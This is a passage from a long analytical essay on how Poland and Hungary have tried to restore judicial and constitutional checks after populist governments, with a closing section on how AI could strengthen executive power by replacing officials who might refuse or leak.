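| Article 7 | Opened in 2017, no vote | Opened in 2018, no vote |
| Court cases | Supreme Court judges kept their posts, disciplinary chamber replaced by a similar one | Most retired judges did not regain senior posts, university ruling came too late |
| Withheld money | About €35 billion in recovery funds approved in 2022, none paid | Judges' council gained powers in 2023, about €10 billion unfrozen, much of the rest still withheld |

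In 2023 Hungary made a real concession by giving the judges' own council more say over the head of the National Judicial Office. But the Commission released €10 billion in EU funds the day before a summit at which Orbán had threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament sued over the decision. Whatever the Commission's reasons, Orbán learned from the timing that threatening a veto could bring Hungary money.

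EU membership may also have helped countries that never reached this point. In the five Eastern European states where populist leaders did little lasting damage, judicial independence held at about 3.0, and Kaufman thinks EU pressure is a possible reason. But Hungary and Poland backslid as members, so membership alone is not enough.

Before the governments changed, the EU had saved some judges' posts and won one modest reform, but it had not made either government give up control of its constitutional court. The withheld money also became an election issue. Donald Tusk in Poland and Péter Magyar in Hungary both promised to get it released, which gave voters who cared little about judges a practical reason to care about the dispute. Poland's recovery money started to arrive only after Law and Justice left office.

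## How do successors restore checks? Poland and Hungary

When voters remove a leader who captured the courts, the judges, prosecutors and regulators that leader chose stay behind. They hold their posts lawfully, or at least under rules that parliament passed, and many have years left to serve. Leaving them in place lets the defeated party go on blocking laws, but removing them breaks the rule that protects independent officials from governments that dislike them, and gives the next government a precedent. Every restoration, meaning a successor government's attempt to rebuild checks that its predecessor removed, faces this dilemma.

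The governments that set out to restore checks in Poland and Hungary had very different powers. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. With every member voting, it needed 276 votes to override a presidential veto and 307 to amend the constitution. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party has had enough seats since April 2026 to rewrite the constitution alone. So Poland's government reinterpreted or bent laws that it could not change, while Hungary's changed the constitution.

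### Poland's television and prosecutors

Poland's new government began with public television, which had campaigned openly for the Law and Justice party while that party governed. In 2016 Law and Justice had created a National Media Council to choose the broadcaster's managers, and the council members' terms outlasted the 2023 election. On 19 December 2023 the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, dismissed the managers himself, using the state's rights as the company's shareholder. The news channel TVP Info went off the air the next day.

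Sienkiewicz relied on a 2016 Constitutional Tribunal ruling that parliament had wrongly excluded the broadcasting regulator from these appointments. The ruling supported his view that the National Media Council should not have been choosing managers, but it did not give a minister the power to choose them. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, then vetoed a spending law that included 3 billion złoty for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them. A registry court at first refused to record the new managers, and the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, a long-standing critic of Law and Justice, said the method raised serious legal doubts.

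The justice minister, Adam Bodnar, used a similar technique on the prosecutor's office in January 2024. Dismissing the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, required the president's written consent, which Duda would not have given. Bodnar announced that Barski's return from retirement in 2022 had relied on an expired provision and that he had therefore never validly held the post. In September 2024 three Supreme Court judges ruled that Barski was still the national prosecutor. Bodnar rejected the ruling because all three had been appointed through a judicial council that Law and Justice had politicised.

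These steps gave viewers a different news service and allowed prosecutors to investigate the previous government, but they did little to make public television or the prosecution service independent. A minister's appointees run public television, and the offices of justice minister and prosecutor general, which Law and Justice merged in 2016, are still held by one person.

### Three thousand judges

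The National Council of the Judiciary nominates Poland's judges. Judges chose most of its members until 2018, when the Law and Justice party gave that power to politicians. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the council was no longer independent, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2021 (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026). By then the council was nominating judges every month. About 3,000 judges now hold posts through the changed council's nominations, and anyone who loses a case before one of them has grounds to challenge the judgment.

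Duda sent the main bills on the courts that parliament passed in 2024 to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of vetoing them. Law and Justice had packed the tribunal, and the bills never took effect. Karol Nawrocki, who won the presidency in 2025 with Law and Justice's support, vetoed the next bill on the council.

The coalition then changed the council without a new law. Under rules made by Law and Justice, parliament elects the council's 15 judges. In May 2026 parliament chose 15 new ones, and according to TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek*, the governing parties put forward 13 of them after assemblies of judges around the country had selected them. The politicians kept their legal power to choose and used it to confirm the judges' choices. This is the cleanest repair Poland has made, but also the easiest to undo, because another majority can go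 back to choosing its allies.

On 22 October 2026 parliament passed a bill to deal with the judges already in post. It would have cancelled every nomination the council made between 2018 and May 2026, vacating the posts and opening them to new competitions. Judges promoted from a lower post would have returned to it, though the ministry could have let them keep working in their current court until the competition ended. Parties could have reopened cases only in limited circumstances.

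Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 30 November, saying that it divided judges "into better and worse" and that an ordinary law could not undo appointments the constitution entrusts to the president. According to naTemat's *Żurek uderza w Nawrockiego po drugim wecie. "Woli pilnować spuścizny Ziobry"*, he also argued more generally that nobody can restore the rule of law by constitutionally doubtful methods. Waldemar Żurek, who had succeeded Bodnar as justice minister, replied that the veto left people unsure whether their judgments would stand. He added that the European Court of Human Rights had resumed 1,600 Polish cases on the matter that month, and that each could end in compensation.

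Nawrocki's objection to the bill's breadth had some merit. The bill sorted judges by nomination date, so it treated someone promoted for loyalty the same as someone who had applied for a first job in the same period. But he offered no narrower bill, and his position that all the nominations were equally good contradicts both the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling and the European one. Żurek says he has a "plan B" but has not revealed it.

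### Two versions of one tribunal

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has been in dispute since 2015. According to *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak 2026), the outgoing parliament, led by Tusk's party, rushed through the election of five judges in its last weeks. Law and Justice then won the parliamentary election, refused to recognise any of the five and elected five of its own. The tribunal ruled that three of the first five had been lawfully elected, so Tusk's party had overreached on two seats and Law and Justice on three. Law and Justice ignored the ruling. Poles call the judges who took the three disputed seats *dublerzy*, or understudies.

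Tusk's government treated the whole tribunal as compromised by the understudies and by doubts about how its presidents were appointed. It stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings, leaving 85 unpublished by November 2026, and its parliamentary majority did not fill vacant seats for more than a year. Law and Justice objects that parliament had a duty to fill them. In March 2026 the majority changed course, and it elected eight judges in about six months. Because so many vacancies had built up, those eight made up a majority of the 15 seats.

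Nawrocki refused to receive the oaths of five of the eight, citing their qualifications or the way parliament had elected them. One of the five, Maciej Berek, had been a minister and a close ally of Tusk. The five swore their oaths in parliament or before a notary and sent the documents to the president's office. Bogdan Święczkowski, the tribunal's president and a former prosecutor close to Law and Justice, would not let them sit.

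The government has the stronger case on the oath. The Venice Commission held in October that the president must receive the judges' oaths promptly and has no say in whom parliament elects. It recommended that, if he refuses, judges should be able to complete the oath without him, provided they use the prescribed words, someone verifies the act and he receives the record (24Kurier's *Komisja Wenecka*).

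In late October, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, claimed authority as the judge with the longest career and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. The new judges entered the building with an escort from the State Protection Service. Nawrocki abandoned a trip to Senegal in mid-flight and arrived at the tribunal in the early hours of the morning. Law and Justice called these events a coup.

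Whether the new leadership is lawful depends on how the quorum is counted. The tribunal's general assembly needs two-thirds of its 15 members, or ten, and only the eight new judges attended. Korwin-Piotrowska's supporters subtracted the two suspended leaders and the last understudy, which left 12 members and lowered the quorum to eight. Nawrocki considered only three of those eight to be judges. Polish constitutional lawyers rejected this method of counting, according to the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda. If it were allowed, it is hard to see what would stop any eight members from suspending enough colleagues to make themselves a quorum.

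The new leadership quickly passed a budget and distributed pending cases by lot, which keeps a tribunal's president from steering sensitive cases to friendly judges. Prosecutors accuse Święczkowski of obstructing the new judges, and on 18 November the assembly lifted his immunity, as Deutschlandfunk's *Abgelöster Präsident des Verfassungsgerichts verliert Immunität* (2026) reports. He does not recognise the decision.

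That same day the Supreme Court resolved that a tribunal ruling is valid only if issued by judges who took the oath in the president's presence, and that rulings take effect even if the government refuses to publish them. Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports that Żurek considers the resolution void because unlawfully appointed judges took part. Each side can now reject any judgment by disputing how the judges took office. Szczerbiak calls this legal dualism, in which a court's authority depends on the reader's politics.

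In early December Żurek said the government might take several disputes with Nawrocki to the tribunal, including ambassadors' nominations and the status of the 3,000 judges (Rzeczpospolita's *Żurek zapowiada kolejny ruch rządu. Nawrocki może mieć nowy problem* (2026)). The tribunal, whose rulings the government refused to publish for nearly three years, may therefore decide the matters on which parliament cannot override a veto. If it does, Nawrocki and the Supreme Court will almost certainly ignore its rulings.

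Tusk's government succeeded with the European Union. In February 2024 the European Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, and that May it ended the Article 7 procedure against the country. The Commission acted largely on the basis of a reform plan, since no law on the courts had taken effect. The government has had less success at home. An IBRiS poll published on 5 November put Tusk's party at 27.2 percent, 2.5 points lower than before the takeover of the tribunal, while parties to its right gained. Poland votes again in 2027, and a Law and Justice government could cite each of these methods as precedent.

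### Hungary's second supermajority

Tisza won about 53 percent of the vote on 12 April 2026 and 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that this mirrors Fidesz's result in 2022. A proportional count would have given Tisza about 105 seats, enough to govern but far short of two-thirds. Magyar's power to restore checks therefore comes partly from the disproportional electoral system that helped weaken them.

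Some of his government's earliest decisions reduced its own power or ended abuses. According to a June 2026 statement by Human Rights Watch, the government let the long state of emergency lapse, kept Hungary in the International Criminal Court and dropped charges against organisers of the Pride march. The lapse of the emergency matters most for restoring checks, because the emergency had let Orbán's cabinet rule by decree.

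The first constitutional change, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting every term since May 1990. Term limits are an ordinary check, and this one also binds Magyar. But counting past terms excludes only Orbán, who has served 20 years. A limit that started with the current government would have restrained Magyar just as much.

### The 17th Amendment

The government published a much larger amendment on 22 June, gave the public five days to comment and passed it on 13 July. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, calls it the most far-reaching change since Fidesz adopted the constitution in 2011. The table's last column is a judgment about who gains.

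| Subject | Before | After | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the republic, Tamás Sulyok | In office until 2029 | Term ends at once, parliament elects a successor | Government |
| Constitutional judges | Twelve-year terms, no age limit since 2013 | Nine-year terms, retirement at 70 | Government, which can fill the vacancies |
| President of the Constitutional Court | Parliament elects | The judges elect | Court |
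| Court's review of tax and budget laws | Restricted | Full | Court |
| Heads of the Kúria and the judicial office | Nine-year terms, president of the republic chooses candidates | Six-year terms, judges propose up to three candidates | Judges |
| Budget Council | Can veto the budget | Cannot | Government |
| Cardinal laws (two-thirds needed) | About 35 subjects | Fewer, with taxes and state assets among those removed | Future governments without a supermajority |
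| Members of parliament | No limit | Twelve years, counting past service | Government, at the next election |

The change to cardinal laws is good evidence of Tisza's intentions, because the party has two-thirds of parliament and gains nothing from the change today. A later government with a bare majority will gain, and Fidesz could lead that government. Orbán's coalition did the opposite, adding subjects that its successors could not change with a bare majority.

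The limit on members of parliament looks much worse. It bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), published in Magyar Nemzet, a daily sympathetic to Fidesz, notes that it affects nobody in Tisza's parliamentary group, which is unsurprising for such a new party. The official explanation mentions the renewal of public institutions, but that aim would not require counting years served before the rule existed. Critics told Gizińska's institute that no other EU country has such a limit. Fidesz can find other candidates by 2030, so the rule does not fix the election, but it does take experienced opponents off the ballot by law.

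On 1 September, the age limit ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt. Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz minister, also left because of his years in parliament, leaving five seats vacant. Tisza could fill all five without opposition votes, as Fidesz could after 2010.

Three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group, want the judges removed but object to using an age limit to do it. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) argue that the problem is how the judges were chosen, whatever their age: Fidesz elected them after cutting the opposition out of nominations. Under the age limit, a judge of 71 goes while a judge of 55 elected by the same procedure stays. The lawyers would have ended the term of every judge chosen that way, which would have removed more judges but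 by a criterion that matches the complaint. They also wanted new rules to give today's opposition, chiefly Fidesz, a real part in choosing successors, but the amendment contains no such rules.

The lawyers are equally critical of the plan for the president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. He got the post through a law tailored to him, despite clear opposition from judges. The lawyers would have used a one-off clause to remove him as soon as parliament had a successor. The government instead decided to let judges start a recall, which politicians have suggested will need two-thirds of the votes cast. Under that rule, if 60 percent of the votes were for removal, he would still head the judiciary even though most of the judges who voted had publicly rejected him.

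### A court that could not look

Sulyok, a constitutional lawyer whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024, refused to resign. Before the draft was public, he asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use an amendment to end an official's term. He also wrote to the Venice Commission on 29 May. On 19 June seven of the court's 15 judges withdrew from the case, enough to halt it. In July he signed the amendment that dismissed him, together with a formal protest. The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said the law left him no choice. He left office on 19 July.

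Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the clause on Sulyok, the age limit for judges and the limit on members of parliament. In August the court rejected all three petitions without examining their substance. It held that it may check only whether parliament followed the procedure for amending the constitution, and that parliament had done so. According to the Hungarian news site 444, Fidesz itself had imposed that restriction in 2013.

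Fidesz had argued in its petition that an election winner may use parliament's powers for one term but may not treat its own programme as the people's unlimited will. This is a good argument, and close to what the Venice Commission told Fidesz in 2013. Fidesz also had to explain why the coalition had been right to end the term of András Baka, the chief justice, in the same way. It said that Baka's court had become a new institution, whereas the clause on Sulyok concerned one man. The European Court of Human Rights had already rejected the claim that Baka's removal was merely a reorganisation.

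Five judges dissented over Sulyok and three over each of the other clauses. Polt dissented every time, including on the rule that was about to end his own term. So did Tünde Handó, whom Fidesz had put in charge of court administration in 2011. Attila Horváth's dissent compared the reasoning to the doublethink in George Orwell's *1984*. Parliaments that Fidesz controlled had elected every judge in the majority, yet they ruled against Fidesz. They may have been applying a clear text, or they may have considered who could now amend the constitution, but the votes alone are not enough to determine their motives.

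In August parliament elected Baka president. His term lasts until a new constitution takes effect, or five years at most. The mayor of Budapest, quoted in The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary’s New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*, said that the Orbán system had started with Baka's dismissal and ended with his election. Few Hungarians have a better record of criticizing governments. But a one-sentence clause created the vacancy he filled, just as one had removed him as head of his court in 2012.

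### Money, foundations and state media

As in Poland, the EU released frozen funds to Hungary partly on the basis of promises. Magyar's government negotiated the release of €16 billion in return for commitments that included fighting corruption and joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz politician, claims that the Commission overlooks violations by a government whose policies it likes (Infostart's *amit a Tisza Párt tett, az objektív mérce szerint nem védhető* (2026)). The speed of both releases lends his claim some support, though Orbán's government had also received €10 billion in 2023 after a modest reform.

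The Heritage Foundation (2026) objects that the constitutional package goes well beyond what Brussels asked for and will make it harder for Hungary to resist Brussels later. The package does go further, since nobody in Brussels had demanded a limit on members of parliament. But it also gives Hungary's own constitutional judges more power to review laws, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will weaken Hungary's resistance.

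The government also used a constitutional amendment to abolish the asset-management foundations to which Fidesz had moved universities and other public property. The richest foundation had financed Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a college and think-tank close to Orbán. An ordinary majority had no power over the foundations' boards, but the government had a supermajority. The court turned away Fidesz's challenge to this amendment too, a week before the ruling on Sulyok.

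A new National Asset Recovery and Protection Office is to trace and recover public property that ended up in private hands. Supporters see it as a lasting way to fight corruption. Fidesz told the Venice Commission that the office has extremely wide powers and that people have only limited ways to appeal against some of its measures, according to Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026). Many of the office's first targets will be rich men close to Orbán, but the objection deserves attention whoever raises it, because a later government could just as easily target its critics through a body that can seize property without a full appeal.

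Parliament changed the ownership of the public media by law, and the government temporarily shut down the state news service. It also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created to investigate organisations with foreign funding. The private outlets that depended on state advertising are shrinking without a government order, because the advertising has stopped.

### Was it right to remove Sulyok?

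Human Rights Watch wrote in June that Magyar's government had a mandate to repair the damage of the Fidesz years, including the placement of loyalists in key posts. But it objected that five days was too little for consultation, that the constitution already provided for impeachment, and that the plan resembled the way Fidesz had forced out judges. Hidvéghi also argues that parliament could have impeached Sulyok if he had broken the law, and says it chose an amendment because he had not.

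Impeachment would have failed, because it requires an intentional breach of the constitution or the law, and the Constitutional Court, still under Polt, would have decided the case. Magyar mainly faulted Sulyok for staying silent. Nóra Chronowski, a constitutional lawyer who defends the removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), gives the clearest example. In April 2025 Sulyok signed, without comment, an amendment that let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual nationals with no legal remedy and gave the government a constitutional basis for banning Pride. In her view, a president who accepted that and then spoke up when his own job was at stake was not defending the rule of law.

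She also argues that the clause was tied to a purpose and to a transitional period, that Sulyok remained free to stand again, and that Tisza had announced the change in its manifesto. The manifesto helps her case, because Fidesz had not promised a new constitution in 2010. The freedom to stand again had no practical value while Tisza had the votes to choose the president. She cites two older clauses in the constitution that ended named officials' terms, one of them Baka's, and acknowledges that European courts condemned both removals. She answers that Fidesz used such clauses to weaken the rule of law and Tisza used one to rebuild it, but governments that shorten judges' terms commonly claim a similar purpose.

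Sulyok's own submission, Sándor Palace's *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), argues that Hungary's presidents have answered to the law since 1990 but never to the governing majority. It warns that if parliament may dismiss a president for having been too quiet, a future president could lose the post just as easily for speaking up.

The government's case also depends on how much harm Sulyok could have done. Constitutional scholars call such holdovers veto players, and IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* warns that a defeated leader can "activate" them. Its evidence is a letter that Orbán sent Sulyok after the election about a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The letter shows that Orbán tried to do this, but not that Sulyok complied.

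Sulyok had few formal powers. He could return a bill to parliament once or refer it to the Constitutional Court, but he could do neither to a constitutional amendment over its content. His one dangerous power was to dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March, and Fidesz's appointees on the Budget Council could have blocked the budget with a veto. The amendment that removed him also abolished that veto, which eliminated the strongest practical reason for removing him in July. The most likely remaining reason is symbolic, though about 70 percent of Hungarians supported his removal.

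None of this means that Magyar should have left every loyalist in place. The Bulwark's essay calls his difficulty "the problem of means". It contrasts a ruling by Hungary's Constitutional Court, that nobody can create a constitutional state by unconstitutional means, with the philosopher Jacques Maritain's view that moral rules stay the same while the right way to apply them changes with the situation. Sadurski, who wishes the new government well, says that Magyar has decided to fight fire with fire and leaves open whether that is good for Hungarian democracy. The best argument for Magyar's approach is Poland, where three years of vetoes have left 3,000 appointments in doubt.

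The Venice Commission may narrow the dispute. It moved Sulyok's request from its urgent procedure to the ordinary one, which Magyar Nemzet regards as ignoring the problem. The Commission will consider his questions, and others the government has added, on 11 and 12 December (Sereg 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*). Its answer will not be binding and will come almost five months after he left office.

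### Restoration or a new aggrandizement?

Fazekas and colleagues apply a test drawn from the Venice Commission's earlier reasoning, under which ending a protected term can be acceptable if the government justifies it clearly, consults widely beforehand, goes no further than it needs to and lets an independent procedure select the successor. They believe President Sulyok had failed in his duties badly enough to justify removal. But the official explanation consisted of one vague phrase about an extraordinary authorisation by the voters, the consultation took five days, and Tisza's votes alone chose the next president. They also reject the government's argument that the measure was transitional, because the removal is permanent even if the rules are temporary.

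This test covers only the removal of people. For the many clauses in Hungary and Poland that do something else, it helps to ask where the power ends up. A government that lets judges choose their own president, or lets an emergency lapse, has less power afterwards, which is never the effect of executive aggrandizement. By this measure most of the 17th Amendment restores checks. But the government gained an office when Sulyok was removed, and five seats through vacancies on the Constitutional Court, though ten of the older judges remain. In Poland the new judicial council also restores a check, while control of public television and the prosecutor's office has mostly moved from the old government to the new one.

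A harder test is to swap the parties, as with the invented country's three rules. Tisza's limit on members of parliament fails because a version that counted only future service would renew parliament just as well by the late 2030s without hurting Fidesz now. The quorum at Poland's tribunal also fails, because nobody in Tusk's coalition would accept it if eight judges loyal to Law and Justice had calculated it by the same subtraction.

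Popularity doesn't exempt a government from these tests and may be a reason to apply them more strictly. In August about 70 percent of Hungarian voters backed Tisza and about 20 percent backed Fidesz. With that much support, Magyar doesn't need an unfair advantage, but few voters would punish him for taking one.

### The constitution still to come

On 4 December Magyar opened the drafting of a new constitution by publishing a bill on how to do it. 444's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026) gives the details. Citizens have until 15 January to comment, and the whole process should take about a year. A 40-member body will assist the government:

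| Who nominates | Members |
|---|---|
| Governing party | 10 |
| Opposition groups in parliament | 6 |
| Parties outside parliament | 4 |
| Civil organisations working on the rule of law | 7 |
| Bar association, judges' council and prosecutor general | 1 each |
| Law faculties and research institutes | 10 |

Fidesz wrote its constitution in private and held no referendum on it. This time the governing party names only a quarter of the drafting body's members, and Magyar has promised a referendum. The Russian state news agency TASS reports in *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution* that he expects parliament to approve the main principles in February and the referendum to follow in 2027. It adds that he favours direct election of the president, which would answer Sulyok's question about accountability because voters would choose the president themselves.

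The body's role is to assist, however, and Tisza's 141 votes are enough to adopt any text, even if the body's members object. A referendum alone does not solve this, since voters in Venezuela and Ecuador also approved constitutions that strengthened the presidents who proposed them. Requiring some opposition votes would constrain the government much more, but it would also give Fidesz a veto. For that reason, when the Helsinki Committee's lawyers proposed a role for the opposition in choosing judges, they asked for safeguards against stalling.

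Magyar also said that the electoral and party funding laws would have to change before the next election, due in 2030. The winner's surplus and the single round of voting helped turn Tisza's 53 percent of the vote into a supermajority. Giving them up would be a bigger concession than any his party has made so far. If the new law keeps them, the next party to win by a wide margin will be able to rewrite the new constitution alone.

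## How could AI change what an executive can do?

No leader has dismantled a check alone. Police escorted El Salvador's replacement judges into the court building, and Hungary's president signed the orders that retired judges at 62. In Turkey, somebody had to compile the lists of the more than 100,000 public employees dismissed by emergency decree. Any of these people could have refused, stalled or told a journalist. If officials do this often enough, a leader can't carry out even a lawful decision.

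Officials can check a leader by refusing to cooperate, but this check is easy to overlook because most comply. The best evidence that it matters is how hard leaders work to replace people who might refuse, such as Venezuela's lower-court judges and the American inspectors general. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken this check because software that reads files, drafts orders and acts on instructions can do some of the work that leaders now need willing people to do.

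Defying an elected leader is not always democratic, as the officers who briefly removed Chávez in 2002 and the soldiers who tried to overthrow Turkey's government in 2016 showed. American law protects a narrower kind of disobedience. It shields federal employees from punishment if they refuse to break the law, according to *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026). Officials may also refuse an order because they fear prosecution under a later president or find it too distasteful to carry out. By default, an AI system has none of these reasons to refuse, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect its builders to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires something else.

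### Fewer people, fewer leaks

Project Maven, the US defence department's programme for analysing video with AI, lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000, according to Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. Those figures can show what happens to leaks when staff numbers fall. Suppose a programme of that size is doing something illegal, and each person working on it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

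1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent with 2,000 people

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent with 20 people

The calculation assumes that everyone knows what the programme is doing and decides independently. In practice, analysts often see only fragments, and one person's complaint can encourage another's. But a leader can hand-pick 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000, so the real fall could be steeper. O'Keefe and colleagues list the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed among the scandals that became public only because insiders spoke up.

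Unlike leaking, refusing to carry out an order works only when many officials do it. If one in 2,000 refuses, a colleague does the work. AI weakens this kind of resistance by making the government less dependent on the people who might refuse.

An obedient system is dangerous partly because control of it can be concentrated. O'Keefe and colleagues call AI a centralising technology because a government can control data centres and the files that make up a model more easily than the skills of millions of workers. They also ask how to prevent a gap between the government's AI tools and everyone else's. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems would have an advantage over courts, journalists and rival parties even if those systems were imperfect.

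If the old leader can still lose office, such a system would in one respect be easier to replace than a loyal appointee. A new government could change a model's instructions on its first day, while Péter Magyar's government needed a constitutional amendment to remove Hungary's president.

### A president in every memo

Rozenshtein, a former lawyer at the US justice department, argues that the real limit on presidents has been practical. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who can stall a directive, misread it or not know what the president wants. In an October 2025 lecture, he described five ways AI could remove such limits. The table compares them with what has happened since.

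| Source of power | What AI would add | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Constant AI-driven attacks justify permanent emergency powers | Supreme Court struck down emergency tariffs (February 2026) |
| Law enforcement | Software detects every violation, so officials need not choose among them | Still a forecast |
| Public messaging | Personalised government messages drown out critics | President's party lost Congress (November 2026) |
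| National security | Secret, opaque systems act before anyone can review them | Appeals court deferred to the defence department over an AI supplier (September 2026) |
| Control of officials | A model of the president's preferences checks their work | Supreme Court widened the power to dismiss agency heads (June 2026) |

In the last and most original of these, developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would then use the model to check whether each memo and draft rule matched what the president would want. A president has time for perhaps 30 major issues, but the model could supply a presidential "opinion" on a wetlands permit or an organic label. To keep the model accurate, officials could ask the president to confirm a small sample of decisions.

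A check of this kind would change both what officials write and what they decide, because they would know which drafts the model was likely to flag. DiNapoli (2026), replying to Rozenshtein, adds that a model centred on the Oval Office could also change the records of how presidents make decisions. If a model rejects a proposal before any human reads it, investigators may find no memo in which anyone gave the order.

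Rozenshtein's first premise, that judges nearly always defer in emergencies, looks weaker than it did when he gave the lecture. He cited Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power, and the Supreme Court has since struck them down. The premise about control looks stronger after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

His enforcement example is an immigration system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates a case against each of them. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that officials would pursue only serious cases, so enforcing every rule would punish people more than Congress intended. But a leader who wants to weaken opponents would gain more from detecting every violation and choosing whom to pursue than from enforcing the law against everyone.

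Governments can already send inspectors to their critics, as those in Hungary and elsewhere have done, but AI would let them do this to thousands of people at once. Suppose tax officials can examine 1 percent of businesses a year, and half of all businesses have broken some rule. If officials choose businesses at random, a newspaper owner has a 1-in-200 chance of a penalty each year. If software checks every business, the government can find out whether the owner has broken a rule and penalize the owner while ignoring other violators. A court could detect this selective enforcement only if it could see whom the software flagged and whom officials spared.

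Rozenshtein's claim that information dominance would make it impossible to resist the other mechanisms is the hardest to reconcile with recent elections. Fidesz had captured most of Hungary's media and still lost in April 2026. His evidence for AI propaganda comes from China, where leaked documents describe a company's system that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. He says the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan, but he does not say how many people it persuaded.

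### Would the state still need its citizens?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but that the state's dependence on people may matter more. States need taxes from workers, officials to run the administration, and soldiers and police who will obey. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. A government whose security forces come from the population also can't treat that population too badly, because those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does.

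If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, the tax revenue would come from their owners. If they also ran the police, the courts and government offices, the state would lose most of its practical reasons to care what citizens wanted. People might still vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring the result.

*Gradual Disempowerment* depends on a forecast that AI will displace human labour across nearly the whole economy. This is a much stronger condition than Rozenshtein's, since he thinks today's tools are enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points to uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption.

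The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. A state that does not tax its people can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens have less leverage over it. Power is a better basis for the comparison than poverty. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens.

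Venezuela only partly supports the idea that leaders can dismantle checks more easily when the state depends less on its citizens. The country relied on oil income through decades of competitive elections before Chávez, so oil alone can't explain why its checks fell after 1999. Orbán, Erdoğan and Bukele all dismantled checks in countries that depended on ordinary taxpayers. Dependence on citizens evidently does not prevent executive aggrandizement, but it may still limit what a leader can do afterwards. Venezuela's oil workers lost their 2002 strike, but they could threaten the state's main source of income. They could not have done so if machines had run the industry.

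The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the government for their living. A government that paid most voters most of their income could promise them, or threaten to withhold, far more money than Orbán could with his extra month's pension in 2022.

### What governments have done so far

The best-documented case of the US government using AI on its own staff came in early 2025. Federal employees received an email offering deferred resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model, Llama 2, to sort the replies. A later email asked employees to describe their accomplishments that week, and AI helped assess whether their work was "mission critical". Rozenshtein infers that the same tools could rate an employee's tone or loyalty, but he does not claim that the department did this. It is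 unclear how many, if any, of that year's departures from the civil service depended on software.

Government use of AI is growing from a low base. Rozenshtein reports that the number of uses of generative AI in federal agencies rose ninefold in a year, and that the defence department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. These figures don't distinguish tools that summarise meetings from tools that select people for investigation. In May 2026, six months after his lecture, Rozenshtein and his co-authors wrote that the most advanced systems had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, and that governments are notoriously slow to adopt software.

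Slow adoption of AI across the bureaucracy is only partly reassuring, because a leader can benefit from using it in a few offices. Small teams can use it to screen staff, search for violations by critics and draft bills, even if ministries such as agriculture do not adopt it. Still, leaders dismantled every check described so far without AI.

### A supplier that refused

When software does an official's work, the company that supplies it gains some of the official's power to refuse. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic rejected a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop its restrictions on using its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The military was already using Claude in classified systems, reportedly including in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro that January, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania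 care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, barring its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
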